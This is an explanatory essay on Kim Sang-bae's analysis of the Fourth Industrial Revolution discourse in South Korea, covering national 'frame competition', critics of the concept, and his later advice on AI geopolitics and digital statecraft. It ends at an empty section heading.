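# Kim Sang-bae on the Fourth Industrial Revolution and South Korea's Future Strategy

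## What was the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and why did South Korea take it up?

The Fourth Industrial Revolution (4차 산업혁명) is the claim that artificial intelligence, connected devices and related technologies amount to a new industrial revolution, after those of steam, electricity and the computer. The World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation behind the annual Davos meeting, popularised the idea in January 2016. Less than two years later, South Korea had a presidential committee named after it. Kim Sang-bae (김상배), a professor of international relations at Seoul National University who studies technology and power, wrote about the idea in 2017 and 2018. He was interested in what states gain by describing a technology one way rather than another, and the Korean debate provided many examples.

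### From a German factory programme to Davos

The number four came from Germany, where the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence published a text on "Industrie 4.0" in 2011. Its subtitle described the Internet of Things as leading the way to a fourth industrial revolution. Industrie 4.0 became the German programme to upgrade manufacturing with networked digital systems. The programme centres on cyber-physical systems, which are machines whose sensors and software let them exchange data and adjust their own work. A 2016 column from UNIST, a science and technology university in Ulsan, explained to Korean readers that the approach was attractive because a decentralised, self-running plant can fill each customer's order at close to the price of mass production.

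Kim Joo Hee (2018), in *4차 산업혁명과 독일의 담론, 전략 그리고 제도*, a study of Germany's discourse, strategy and institutions, traces how Industrie 4.0 went from an early vision of factories with hardly any people to a wider discourse about the German economy, and then to one about standards. ("Discourse", 담론, here means the shared way of talking about a subject that settles what counts as the problem and the remedy.) The German government saw the programme as a way to keep Germany's lead in mechanical engineering. It added a companion scheme on labour, Arbeiten 4.0, which dealt with working conditions well beyond the factory. It also promoted RAMI 4.0, a reference model for the signals and interfaces that machines need to work together, and used the G20 to win other countries' cooperation on standards. Kim Joo Hee sees all this as typical of German capitalism, with government, industry, researchers and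 workers bargaining over the details.

Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, kept the number from the German term Industry 4.0 but broadened the subject, first in a *Foreign Affairs* essay in December 2015 and then in a book the next month. He extended it from production to economies, governments and human identity, and included physical and biological technologies such as robotics and gene editing alongside digital ones. In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Philbeck and Davis (2019), both then at the Forum, complain that people often treat Industry 4.0 and the Fourth Industrial Revolution as synonyms. They describe Industry 4.0 as one component of the larger idea, focused more narrowly on digitisation and productivity in manufacturing.

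Philbeck and Davis also defend the word "fourth". In their account, each revolution builds on the one before. The digital technologies of the third needed the electricity and telecommunications of the second, and the technologies of the fourth depend on existing digital systems. Cheap sensors and machine learning bring computing into physical surroundings and, combined with gene editing and advanced imaging, may bring it into the body as well. They call the result "epi-digital", meaning a new layer built on digital technology.

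This is a reasonable description of how technologies build on one another. It is harder to say whether it describes a *revolution*, but Philbeck and Davis are not much concerned with that question. They grant that the concept is "not especially academic", leave the final judgement to historians, and describe it as a deliberately normative tool for getting people to act together. They think the important work is now to shape the revolution's impact rather than define it. Such a concept is hard to refute and easy to adopt, which may partly explain why it spread so quickly. In a *Foreword* for the same journal issue, Schwab (2019) reports that the concept entered common speech in 2016 and caught the attention of political leaders around the world.

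### Why it took hold in South Korea

In March 2016, two months after Davos, AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul. So Young Kim's slides, *Roles of the Fourth Industrial Revolution for Inclusive Growth during the Pandemic* (2020), include a timeline of Korea's dealings with the idea, which lists the match as the "AlphaGo Shock" directly after the Davos meeting. Koreans had just heard that machines were about to transform everything when they watched one defeat a national hero at a game that many had thought safe from computers.

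By June, the subject was appearing widely in policy journals. *4차 산업혁명과 한국산업의 과제* (2016), from KIET, the state institute for industrial economics, opened with the surge of public interest and then turned immediately to the match. It identified three rival definitions of the revolution, as a general convergence of technologies, as Germany's Industrie 4.0, or as a change led by artificial intelligence, and concluded that it was all three. This definition was broad enough for almost any ministry or industry to see itself as part of the revolution.

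AlphaGo seems to have inclined Korean readers to see the Fourth Industrial Revolution as one of AI. Lee Min-hwa (2016), a professor at the science university KAIST, equated it with an "artificial intelligence revolution" in *인공지능과 일자리의 미래*, an essay on AI and the future of jobs. He counted three earlier revolutions, two of matter and one of information, and expected the next ten years to bring as much change as the past hundred. The country, he wrote, could either get ahead or be left behind. His essay conveys the mood of that summer, though it was not a precise forecast.

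Job losses were the most obvious worry. The UNIST column says the Korean "craze" (열풍) of television programmes, newspaper columns and back-to-back conferences began with the Davos agenda and the arrival in Korea of research predicting that new technology would destroy many existing jobs. KIET expected heavy job losses in manufacturing and parts of the service sector, and hoped that entertainment and other creative industries would absorb some of the people affected. It also expected the revolution to alter the ranking of Korea, China and Japan. Its first recommendation was that the government urgently set up an organisation to respond.

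*4차 산업혁명 시대의 변화상과 정책 시사점* (Choi Kye-young, 2016), a July report for KISDI, the state institute for information society policy, argued that the change was real. It gave four reasons to expect an industrial upheaval: new technologies were cheap and easy to scale, scientific innovation was speeding up, products that affected the whole of society kept appearing, and activity in venture capital and other financial markets pointed to a changed future. Choi also expected increasing returns and network effects, in which each additional connection among people, machines and data makes the others worth more. I think most economists would agree that the fourth reason is the weakest, since investors' enthusiasm is evidence of what investors expect. The other three describe trends that had been under way for years, and they don't settle whether a new revolution had begun or an old one was continuing.

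An older fear about economic growth lay behind the fear of machines. In *4차 산업혁명의 한국적 담론과 대응전략 진단*, a diagnosis of the Korean discourse, Yoon Junghyun (2018) argues that the government and the press led the discussion because they saw the Fourth Industrial Revolution as a way out of entrenched low growth. As a result, in Yoon's view, strategy centred on promoting industry and developing technology, few groups in society took part in the debate, and discussion of ethics and social side effects lagged behind. Yoon thought the public might resist changes it had had so little say in.

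Sixteen months later, in October 2017, the government created the organisation that KIET had asked for, the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution (4차 산업혁명위원회). So Young Kim's timeline also includes a KAIST centre on the subject in July 2017, an agreement to cooperate between President Moon Jae-in and Schwab in April 2018, and the opening in December 2019 of a Korea Policy Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which she directed. The center was a joint venture of the science ministry, KAIST and the Forum, which had supplied the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution".

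Korean ministries were still using the phrase in December 2021, when they held a policy conference on the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Robert Atkinson of ITIF, a Washington think tank, gave a keynote there (ITIF, *The 4th Industrial Revolution*, 2021). By September 2024 the phrase had dropped out of the name of the body announcing national technology projects, which was now a National AI Committee.

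Jongheon Kim (2021), in *Promoting the ICT Industry for the future with fears from the past*, observes that the idea of the Fourth Industrial Revolution became the central element of technology governance in Korea but not in other developed countries. After analysing policy documents and media coverage, Jongheon Kim concluded that political and economic elites had actively brought the discourse in. They wanted fresh momentum for the information and communications technology industry and a justification for deregulation. In pursuing both, they revived what Jongheon Kim calls the "developmentalist imaginary", the picture of a nation that lifts itself into the ranks of the developed countries through industry.

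Promoters also paired a desirable future with a fear from the past. Japan had ruled Korea from 1910 to 1945, and they argued that a country that missed the next industrial revolution might be colonised again. This argument could make measures that favoured one industry look like national self-defence. The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, made a similar connection in 2018. Schwab's foreword quotes him recalling that India had been under colonial rule during the first two industrial revolutions and promising that the fourth would not pass it by.

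Documents and newspapers are good evidence of which arguments the promoters used, but weaker evidence of their motives, and weaker still of whether ordinary Koreans found the colonial comparison persuasive. But the main point, that government and media drove the discourse from above, is close to what Yoon had concluded three years earlier. Yoon emphasizes a state that pursued growth too narrowly, while Jongheon Kim emphasizes elites who stood to gain from the alarm. The two accounts are compatible, and both fit with the AlphaGo match, which explains the timing of the excitement much better than it explains the resulting policies.

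### Was there a revolution at all?

Many Koreans doubted the Fourth Industrial Revolution. One book published in 2017 was titled *There Is No Fourth Industrial Revolution* (4차 산업혁명은 없다), and another called it a lie (4차 산업혁명이라는 거짓말). The historian of science Hong Sung-wook wrote about the term as a political buzzword.

Song Sung-soo of Pusan National University was among the sceptics. In *산업혁명의 역사적 전개와 4차 산업혁명론의 위상*, Song (2017) identified the characteristics of the first three industrial revolutions and compared them with the history told by advocates of a fourth. He found considerable problems in that history, both in the technologies it treated as central to each revolution and in the years it gave for their beginnings, which weakens the case for a fourth. Song then proposed conditions that a change must meet to count as an industrial revolution, and concluded that the fourth was so far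 only "a sort of working hypothesis". He thought Korea needed a vision of the future that suited its own situation.

"Working hypothesis" is a milder description than "lie", and probably a fairer one. Historians named the first industrial revolution long after it had begun, when they could see its effects, whereas Schwab named the fourth near what he took to be its start. Song's comparison shows that the advocates had not made their historical case, but it could not rule out that later events would prove them right.

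Two American writers objected on different grounds. Jeremy Rifkin, whose book *The Third Industrial Revolution* came out in 2011, held that the changes Schwab described were a continuation of the third. He argued that digital technology had always worked by turning all sorts of things into information, so a digital revolution that was far from finished should be expected to spread into machines and living bodies. The disagreement was partly about how to number the revolutions, and usage varied at the time. Lee Min-hwa noted that English-speaking countries and the European Union talked of a third industrial revolution, while the Germans talked of a fourth.

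But whether Rifkin was right mattered in practice to a country like Korea. *제4차 산업혁명과 산업의 디지털 전환* (2017), from Korea's software policy institute, SPRI, also treated the fourth revolution as an extension of the third's digital paradigm. Economists of technology often argue that a truly new technology gives latecomers a chance, because it devalues what the leaders already know. SPRI saw only modest novelty this time, and considered this the reason the advanced countries were leading the innovation while the followers scrambled to keep up.

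The economist Robert Gordon saw no new industrial revolution because he saw no clear gain in productivity. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), translated into Korean a year later, he argued that the great inventions of the century after 1870 had transformed American life in a way that computers had not matched, and that the internet had raised productivity for only about a decade before the effect faded. His objection is the easiest to test, and therefore the most vulnerable to later data. Gordon was measuring the American economy up to the mid-2010s, while Schwab's claim concerned technologies that had mostly still to spread, so they could both have been right about their own periods.

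In the study of Germany, Kim Joo Hee sets aside the question of whether the revolution was new or a rhetorical slogan. The German government had adopted it as a national strategy and was turning it into policy, and for Kim Joo Hee that alone made it worth studying. This is a natural approach for a scholar of international politics, because a slogan that governments act on has effects whether or not historians accept it.

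### Kim Sang-bae and his texts

Kim Sang-bae had worked on related problems for years. The biography in his slides for a software industry conference, *변화하는 국제정치와 디지털 패권의 미래* (2024), lists two degrees from Seoul National University, a doctorate in political science from Indiana University in 2000, and a post at Seoul National University since 2003. He has also directed the university's centre for the study of future warfare since 2019, and was president of the Korean Association of International Studies in 2022.

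His 2007 book was about standards competition, the struggle over whose technical specifications everyone else must build to. Its case study was Japan's computer industry and "Wintelism", a word made from Windows and Intel. In the slides, Kim uses the term for the two products' dominance of the world's computer technology and markets, and treats it as a symbol of structural power, the power that comes from setting the terms on which others compete. He published books on networks in 2010 and 2014. Throughout this work, Kim argues that power has been shifting from the possession of resources to position in a network. He was still making this argument to audiences in 2024, when he attributed the United States' lead over China to its place at the centre of the network as well as to the quality of its technology.

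The Fourth Industrial Revolution probably interested Kim because the Korean public was trying to decide whether to follow the German version, which focused on industrial standards, or the much broader Davos version.

Most of what Kim said about the Fourth Industrial Revolution is in two publications. One is *4차 산업혁명과 한국의 미래전략* (The Fourth Industrial Revolution and Korea's Future Strategy), a collection he edited in 2017. The views in each chapter are those of its writer, not necessarily Kim's.

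The other is volume 28 of the journal *세계정치* (World Politics), which Seoul National University's institute of international affairs published on 23 April 2018. The whole issue is about the international politics of the Fourth Industrial Revolution. In the abstract of the opening article, *4차 산업혁명의 국제정치학*, Kim Sang-bae (2018) calls his approach "comparative national strategy" (비교 국가전략론). He compares the discourse, strategy and institutions of Germany, the United States, Japan and China, then draws implications for Korea. He also introduces frame competition (프레임 경쟁), in which states compete to create and spread accounts of a technology that suit their own interests.

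Articles by other scholars then cover the countries one at a time, starting with Kim Joo Hee's on Germany. The article on the United States, *미국의 4차 산업혁명 담론과 전략, 제도* (2018), is mostly about companies. General Electric promoted an "Industrial Internet" and in 2014 formed a consortium with Intel, Cisco and others, while the Silicon Valley firms emphasized cloud computing. The US government had its own Advanced Manufacturing Partnership from 2011, but the article covers the private initiatives first, in a separate section.

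The state was more visible in Japan. In *4차 산업혁명과 일본의 국가전략*, Lee Seung-joo (2018) judges that Japan started later than Germany but responded as a whole government, and that its official growth strategy named the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Cha Jung-Mi's *중국의 4차 산업혁명 담론과 전략, 제도* covers two Chinese national programmes, Made in China 2025 for manufacturing and Internet Plus for the digital economy. Yoon's diagnosis of Korea is the last piece in the issue and, at 48 pages, one of the two longest, slightly longer than Kim's.

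## How did Kim judge the Korean debate and explain the rivalry behind it?

In the abstract of his 2018 article, Kim does not say whether the Korean excitement over the Fourth Industrial Revolution was justified. He mentions Korea at the beginning, where he promises lessons for its future strategy, and again at the end, where he writes that a country seeking a "so-called Korean-style" (이른바 한국형) strategy must understand how the leading powers are competing. He probably uses "so-called" only to introduce the phrase, without sarcasm, since he applies the same word to his own concept, frame competition, one sentence earlier.

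Kim asks what Germany, the United States, Japan and China each stood to gain from their own version of the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Korean sceptics were asking whether the revolution was real, and the government was asking how to respond to it. His choice of question suggests that he thought Koreans had overlooked it, though he does not accuse anyone of doing so.

### The four countries

Kim compares the countries by their discourse, strategy and institutions. Kim Joo Hee's article on Germany, from the same journal issue, helps show how the three differ. The German discourse is the discussion of Industrie 4.0 and its purpose. The strategy is the government's High-Tech Strategy, which is renewed every four years and extends Industrie 4.0 into digital services. The institutions are the bargaining arrangements typical of German capitalism, which political economists call a "coordinated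 market economy" because German firms negotiate much that American firms would leave to the market.

Distinguishing the three is useful, since two governments can use the same slogan for different plans, and a good plan can fail because no organisation can carry it out.

Kim begins with the United States, which had led the world in information technology from the start. Its private companies were strong in cloud computing, which rents out computing power and storage over the internet, and in analyzing very large data sets. He writes that the country was building on these strengths to pursue hegemony (패권) in software and artificial intelligence. In the English version of the abstract, software and AI are instead among the advantages the United States already has, and it aims to maintain its hegemony. In both versions, Kim attributes American strength to private companies and gives the government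 no role of its own.

"Led by private firms" is a fair summary of the American approach but a simplification, because the government was also heavily involved, as the article on the United States in the same issue shows. The Obama administration hoped that its Advanced Manufacturing Partnership, which it renewed in 2013, would combine manufacturing with services based on data and AI. It also used research funding, training and trade policy. Under President Trump, the large technology companies clashed with the government over immigration, trade and the encryption of a terrorism suspect's iPhone, while spending heavily on lobbying to influence regulation. The government kept offering them tax incentives because it wanted their help with the economy.

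Kim groups Germany and Japan together as countries responding to American hegemony, with governments that play a more active part and hope to strengthen manufacturing, where both have a relative advantage. The grouping works in general terms but explains motives less well, at least for Japan. Lee Seung-joo finds four reasons for the Japanese strategy, and rivalry with the United States is not one of them, so Japan might have pursued a similar strategy without it. The government expected the new technologies to have wide effects. It wanted new sources of growth for Abenomics, Prime Minister Abe Shinzo's programme to revive a stagnant economy, and it was already trying to restructure Japanese industry. It also thought that robots, connected devices and big data could help a country whose population was changing.

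China had the widest choice because, in Kim's account, it was growing rapidly in new technologies under government direction and still had the potential to pursue both manufacturing and information technology. It therefore adopted a "two-sided" discourse and strategy. Kim adds "so far" (아직까지), which suggests that China might have to choose between them later.

Cha traces the two-sidedness back to 2007, when the Communist Party's 17th congress put forward the "two fusions" (兩化融合), which meant combining industrialisation with the spread of information technology. This became practical policy in 2015 with Made in China 2025 and Internet Plus, and after the 19th congress in 2017 the government developed more detailed policies for AI and the industrial internet. Officially, the market was to lead and the government to guide, but Cha thinks the older habits of state planning and protecting domestic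 companies continued.

China also had a historical argument, closely related to the Korean one about colonisation. In the Chinese account that Cha describes, the country missed the first two industrial revolutions and fell behind, and imperial powers invaded and humiliated it. Keeping up with the West this time was therefore a matter of survival, as well as a step towards becoming the world's leading power by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic.

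### Frame competition

Kim derives the idea of frame competition from these differences. Each country emphasises a different part of the Fourth Industrial Revolution, one where it is already strong or, in China's case, could be. The countries then compete to shape the future of technology and industry in their own favour, and they use their accounts of the revolution to do so.

A country has a reason to care how others describe the future when the value of its strengths depends on what they buy and build. Otherwise, it could simply invest in what it does well. German machine builders gain if factories around the world decide that the revolution is about better-connected machines, and American cloud companies gain if the same factories decide it is about data. Kim had spent years working on the politics of technical standards, so he would naturally notice this incentive to persuade others.

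In a hypothetical example that is not Kim's, a company in the Korean city of Changwon makes gearbox parts and decides to connect its forty machine tools.

In the German account, the factory's problem is that its machines come from different makers and cannot exchange signals. The remedy is a common standard that lets each part carry a record of the work it still needs and each machine adjust accordingly. The factory shares data with its suppliers and customers, but the data stays closely tied to the equipment and the people who run it. The company still earns its profit by selling parts, though it can now make small batches to order. The machine builders also do well, especially those who helped write the standard, because their products already comply and their competitors have to pay to adapt.

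On the American account, the machines are good enough, but nobody analyses what their sensors record. The factory sends its readings to a cloud service, which compares them with readings from thousands of other factories and predicts when a part will wear out. Suppose this prevents stoppages worth 100 million won a year. The cloud company sets the fee and can raise it once the factory relies on the predictions. Much of the saving may therefore leave Changwon. The company also keeps the accumulated records, which improve its predictions and make it harder for the factory to switch to a rival.

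Both accounts could be true of the same factory, which might sensibly buy German machines and an American cloud service. But a Korean ministry that relied only on the German account would probably subsidise compatible equipment, while one that relied only on the American account would subsidise cloud subscriptions and data analysts. Neither account gives a Korean company a particular reason to own the standard or the platform.

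### What Kim added

Koreans were already comparing national approaches before the Davos meeting. In August 2015, five months earlier, Ha Won-gyu, a researcher at ETRI, the state electronics and telecommunications institute, compared the United States, Germany and Japan in *제4차 산업혁명의 신지평과 주요국의 접근법* (Ha, 2015). He contrasted the first two more sharply than Kim's abstract does. He called the American strategy "cyber to real", because instructions go from the cloud to the factory's machines, and the German strategy "real to cyber", because it begins with high-performance equipment and connects it.

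Ha's examples are also more concrete. At a Siemens plant in Amberg, Bavaria, an unfinished product signalled to the production equipment which component it lacked, and the equipment found and fitted it. General Electric put sensors on aircraft engines and power turbines so that engineers could repair them before they failed. Ha summed up Japan's robot strategy, announced in January 2015, as a way to use the country's strength in robots to avoid becoming a subcontractor to the United States and Europe. This summary supports Kim's view of Japan better than Lee Seung-joo's four motives do.

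The observation that countries were competing and playing to their strengths was not original to Kim Sang-bae. Ha also concluded that all three countries were building on their strengths and trying to be first to control the platforms and standards of the new economy, and he wanted Korea to design a "Korean-style" strategy around its own strengths. By May 2017 the observation was familiar enough to open an industry report, *한국형 4차 산업혁명 Framework과 3대 추진역량*, in which Kim Sang-yun (2017) of the steelmaker POSCO's research institute described the manufacturing powers as entering a contest for global leadership, each with its own advantages.

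Kim did add China, which Ha had left out. More importantly, he treated the descriptions themselves as part of the competition. Ha repeats General Electric's forecast that a one per cent gain in efficiency across aviation, power, healthcare, rail, and oil and gas would be worth 20 billion dollars a year. He also reports that the company was opening Predix, its software for connecting industrial machines, to outside users in the hope of making it a de facto global standard. Ha presents the forecast as evidence of what the technology could do. A reader applying Kim's concept would also notice that General Electric was selling Predix and that the forecast would help to sell it.

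The same suspicion applies to Ha himself, who defined the Fourth Industrial Revolution as a revolution in information and communications technology after 2020 and worked for a state institute that develops such technology. There is no reason to doubt his sincerity. People often define a big change in terms of what they know best, and a definition can serve an institution's interests without anyone planning it.

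Yoon's critique, which closes the journal issue that Kim's article opens, faults how Koreans debated among themselves, with narrow participation and neglect of ethics. Kim is concerned with accounts that came from abroad. The two arguments fit together fairly well, since a debate among a small number of officials and journalists is likely to offer little resistance to an imported account. But neither Kim nor Yoon makes this connection in his abstract, and Yoon's criticisms should not be attributed to Kim.

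There is a small sign that the two projects influenced each other. Yoon had published an earlier version of the article elsewhere, *한국사회의 4차 산업혁명 수용과정과 대응전략의 시사점*. In its abstract, Yoon recommends listening to a wider range of people, developing new industries in balance with traditional ones, and letting technology and society adapt to each other. In the revised version, Yoon adds that Korea must critically reinterpret the global discourse and adapt it to Korean conditions. This addition is much closer to Kim's theme and probably reflects the work the article was now published alongside.

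### Do the frames change anything?

A sceptic could explain all four cases more simply. Americans talk about the cloud because American companies own most of it, and Germans talk about factories because Germany makes the machines. On this view, the discourse describes an industrial structure that would have produced much the same strategy under any name. Kim's account is open to this objection because he says the countries are building on strengths they already had. If a country's discourse always matches its strengths, it is hard to tell what the discourse contributes.

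In China the talk came well before the programmes, with eight years between the "two fusions" and Made in China 2025. This sequence fits the idea that discourse shaped strategy, but it may only show a plan becoming more detailed, because a slogan adopted by a Communist Party congress is already close to being a decision. Cha also observes that the Chinese were less excited than Koreans about the label "Fourth Industrial Revolution" and more interested in specific policies. China evidently did not need that label to have a strategy, though it did have phrases of its own.

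Germany provides better evidence that discourse is partly independent of industrial strength. Kim Joo Hee describes a shift in the German discussion from unmanned factories to standards. The shift took no more than about seven years, and Germany's strength in machine building can't have changed much in that time, so something else must have caused it. The cause could have been persuasion, or engineers discovering that their machines were incompatible. To show that the new discussion changed policy, a historian would want to know what officials planned to fund before it, what they funded afterwards, and which alternatives they rejected.

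The American case is harder for Kim. General Electric's Industrial Internet and Silicon Valley's cloud, the two private initiatives in the article on the United States, each suited its promoters' own products. That seems to fit the simple explanation, but it also leaves it unclear whether the United States had a single frame. In *주요국의 4차 산업혁명과 한국의 성장전략*, a report for KIEP, the state institute for international economic policy, Kim Gyu-pan, Lee Hyung-geun and colleagues (2017) concluded that the Fourth Industrial Revolution in the United States, Germany and Japan was essentially about innovation in manufacturing. Kim Sang-bae, by contrast, saw an American bid for software and AI.

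Kim and the KIEP researchers may have disagreed because they looked at different evidence. The KIEP researchers studied government policy, and the main federal programme was about manufacturing. Kim emphasised the private sector, which included the cloud companies. Both readings are reasonable, which makes it hard to test whether frames cause strategies. An analyst who can choose the American frame after seeing the American strategy will always find a match. A fair test would need a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whose statements count as the country's frame.

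Kim's concept would also have to allow for frames that no state created, since the version that caught on in Korea came from the World Economic Forum. It could probably be extended to foundations and companies, and would then describe a contest with more participants, in which governments sometimes adopt someone else's account for their own purposes.

Countries that import a frame are likely to be the most informative cases, because their industries did not give rise to it. Two such countries might have similar industries, but officials in one might mostly hear the German account while officials in the other mostly hear the American one. If frames matter, the two should begin to differ in what they subsidise and which standards they adopt. If frames only describe existing strengths, both should keep funding what they already do well and merely rename the programmes. Comparing Korean ministry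 budgets from before and after 2016 would be a good place to start. Korea's presidential committee shows that the phrase had reached the country, but a government can rename a budget line without changing the amount. Jongheon Kim's finding that Korean elites used the idea to justify support for an industry they already favoured suggests that interests at least partly shaped the frame.

Kim's advice to Korea doesn't depend much on whether frames shape strategies or merely reflect the strengths of the countries that produce them. If they shape strategies, Koreans who adopt a foreign frame without noticing may let another country set their priorities. If they only reflect strengths, a foreign frame is still a poor guide because it comes with a plan designed for another country's industries.

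## What did Kim think Korea should do about AI and industry?

In the abstract of his 2018 article, Kim recommends only that Korea understand the rival frames. The rest of the abstract is diagnosis, and he does not name technologies or industries that a "Korean-style" strategy should favour or say how government and companies should divide the work.

"Korean-style" is therefore a rather loose description here. A strategy would presumably qualify if its designers knew whose interests each foreign model served and chose with Korea's own in mind. Two officials could follow this advice conscientiously and still disagree about whether to push Korean factories to adopt German standards early or to subsidise a Korean cloud company.

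Other users of the phrase were more specific. At POSCO, Kim Sang-yun gave his "Korean-style" framework the English name "Industrial Connection & Collaboration" and listed three capabilities that Korea would need for it. He thought the country's main industries would reach the limits of their growth if they kept their existing structure and old formula for success. He based his strategy on the problems of Korean industry, which Kim Sang-bae's abstract does not discuss.

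### Was there an opening for latecomers?

Korea's software policy institute, SPRI, approached the problem through economics. Its June 2017 report opens with the question of whether the revolution was a window of opportunity for Korea or a window of ruin.

If latecomers have an opening, a government should invest in the new technology early, before the leaders adjust. A government that accepts SPRI's view that little was new this time has less reason to race the leaders and more reason to ask why its companies make poor use of technology they can already buy.

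SPRI studied farming, shoemaking and retail for answers. The government's Smart Farm project had achieved little because it mainly handed out equipment to farmers who lacked digital infrastructure and software skills. The large companies Dongbu Hannong and LG CNS had the technology for modern farming but failed because they could not resolve a conflict with farmers' organisations. The start-up Manna CEA did better by forming a farming corporation with the local community and crowdfunding the infrastructure.

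Norwegian fish farming offered a more encouraging example. Small producers dominated the industry until a 1991 legal change encouraged companies to grow. AKVA, a local company, automated its equipment and acquired digital skills, mostly by buying software firms. According to the report's Korean summary, stricter environmental rules sped up the industry's digital innovation, but the English summary says looser rules did. The Korean version is probably right, since it describes the effect as surprising.

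SPRI called the Korean problem "system failure", meaning a serious mismatch between a technology and the society that has to use it. It recommended better infrastructure, growth that companies share with the people around them, and laws that leave room for innovation. Equipment and research subsidies alone would not be enough.

SPRI's most dramatic example was the shoe industry. Adidas had opened a robot factory in Ansbach, Germany, where ten people could do work that took 600 at a subcontractor making 500,000 pairs. SPRI expected such factories to take orders away from Korean manufacturers like Taekwang and Samduk, which had automated but still made shoes for other companies' brands. But Adidas closed the Ansbach factory within a few years and took its methods to suppliers in Asia. The Korean companies did depend on their customers, though, who could decide where the shoes were made.

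This is close to Kim's concern with position in a network. The retail case fits his advice less well. Coupang, an online retailer, copied a foreign business model to enter a market that three store chains had controlled since the 1990s, and then spent more than a trillion won on logistics. The borrowed model worked well, at least for getting into the market.

If a ministry had ten billion won to spend on smart farms, an official persuaded by SPRI would put much of it into rural networks and training, and would involve farmers' groups before choosing equipment. An official persuaded by Kim would first ask who writes the software, who keeps the crop data and whether farmers can switch supplier. Each could miss a problem the other would have foreseen. The first might train thousands of farmers to depend on one foreign company, and the second might pay for a Korean system that few farmers can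 operate.

### From factories to security

Kim soon shifted his focus away from factories. In a 2021 article for SPRI's monthly magazine *월간SW중심사회*, he sorted the digital rivalry between the United States and China into ten issues, ranging from semiconductors and batteries through AI platforms to space and military technology. The article barely mentions Germany and Japan, which made up half of his 2018 comparison.

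The Huawei affair explains much of the change. From 2018 the United States tried to restrict the business of Huawei, the Chinese company that was the leading maker of 5G network equipment, and to persuade its allies to join the effort. Kim concluded that buying telecoms equipment could become a diplomatic and security decision for Korea. He thought open conflict over AI had hardly begun but could become serious if the United States restricted exports of AI designs, equipment and expertise. He ended the article by asking, without answering, what Korea should do if it faced another Huawei affair.

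Kim uses the term "complex geopolitics" (복합지정학) for a geopolitics in which technology, security and power are closely linked. In *사이버 안보의 진화*, a talk on cyber security published in January 2023, he accepts that the traditional view of states threatening and defending themselves against one another still matters. But he adds that the internet has so many gaps that attackers usually have the advantage. He also says that malicious software can act without a person directing each step, and that private hackers and companies take part alongside governments. Because investigators often struggle to prove who was responsible for an attack, those involved also compete to give a convincing account of it.

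One of Kim Sang-bae's examples is the 2014 attack on Sony's film studio. Hackers, whom the United States linked to North Korea, tried to stop the release of a comedy about assassinating Kim Jong-un. The US government promised a proportionate response and considered sanctions, turning a film company's computer problem into a dispute between two states. Kim Sang-bae calls this kind of escalation "emergence", a term from complexity theory for the way many small interactions produce a new pattern.

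The same thinking changed his view of what a middle power could do. A middle power (중견국) is a state, such as South Korea, too weak to set the international order alone but strong enough to influence it. In *플랫폼 국가의 부상*, a December 2023 magazine article, Kim wrote that for about ten years Korea had assumed a cooperative world, where it could look for niches and partners in an open network. He now thought world politics looked more like competition between platforms. Members of one platform work together closely, but their connection to outsiders becomes uncertain, much as an app made for one phone system will not run on another.

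Governments and platform companies had also grown more dependent on each other. In Kim's account, the US government regulated its companies loosely at home and increasingly backed them abroad, while the Chinese government regulated strictly at home and used state finance to help Chinese companies expand. He complained that Korea's government and industry were both looking only at the domestic market. This criticism is more direct than anything in the 2018 abstract, but his remedy was still general. He asked only for more serious thought about platform strategy.

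### The advice of 2024 and 2026

Kim was more definite when he spoke to a software industry conference on 3 December 2024. His slides divide the AI rivalry into three contests, over technology, norms and arms. The technology contest includes competition to supply the models, chips and standards that others use. In the contest over norms, governments argue over regulation and what counts as a security threat. The arms contest covers alliances, export controls and weapons.

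Kim first recommended that Korea practice what he called brokerage diplomacy. Some AI companies, such as OpenAI and Google, kept their models closed, while others, such as Meta and Alibaba, released models that outsiders could run and modify. Kim wanted Korean companies to work between these two groups and develop platforms for applying AI. A Korean hospital software company, for example, might use a closed model for one task, adapt an open one for another, and sell the combination to hospitals that could not build it themselves.

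This advice was easier to follow in 2024, when one of the main suppliers of open models was American. As of late 2026, the best open models are Chinese, so a company that works between closed and open models is more likely to also be working between the United States and China. A government that objects to either side can damage its business.

Kim also recommended coalition diplomacy between rich and developing countries. Korea could offer support for "sovereign AI", which a country controls itself, and for models in languages with few speakers. The third task was to help write international norms that both Western and non-Western governments could accept, partly by hosting conferences. Korea had already hosted one such conference, a summit on military AI, in Seoul that September.

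Kim thought Korea needed domestic capacity as well as diplomacy. In his slides, he called for Korean-language AI, Korean platforms that use local data, and attention to the military uses of AI. He was fairly optimistic about Korea's starting point. He ranked the country sixth in the world in AI technology and among the top ten in talent, and mentioned its semiconductor industry and its own search engine. He also said Korea was the only country with a native alternative to Microsoft Word, overlooking Japan's Ichitaro and China's WPS. But he warned that Koreans made very little use of AI and that too many of the country's specialists were leaving.

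Kim's proposal to build Korean platforms is in some tension with his point that AI is a "game of scale" in which domestic capacity will never be enough. Perhaps the two fit together if Korea needs its own models mainly for bargaining. A country that can manage without a foreign supplier for a year or two can refuse bad terms, even if its own model is somewhat worse. Kim does not say how good the domestic model would have to be for this to work, though that determines how much the policy would cost.

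Kim developed the argument with Shin Seung-hyu (신승휴). In the abstract of *디지털 국가책략의 개념화*, an article in a Korean journal of international politics, Kim and Shin (2026) define statecraft as governing at home and acting strategically abroad. They think work on "national strategy" has mostly treated strategy as a series of transactions, and want states to help shape the new international order instead. Digital statecraft (디지털 국가책략), the form of statecraft a state needs in a digital order, has three elements.

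The first is *doksi* (讀時), reading the times, which for Korea means understanding the geopolitics of the AI era. *Jagang* (自强), self-strengthening, means building Korea's own AI capabilities. *Yongse* (用勢) means using a state's network of relationships, and Korea's task here is to find a better position within the US-China rivalry.

Kim's call to read the times is a broader version of his 2018 advice, and his interest in networks predates that advice. The clearest additions are the call for self-strengthening and the emphasis on security. Self-strengthening makes the later advice much more expensive to follow, because building AI requires computing centres and engineers, while a small team of researchers can study foreign strategies.

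### Could Korea carry it out?

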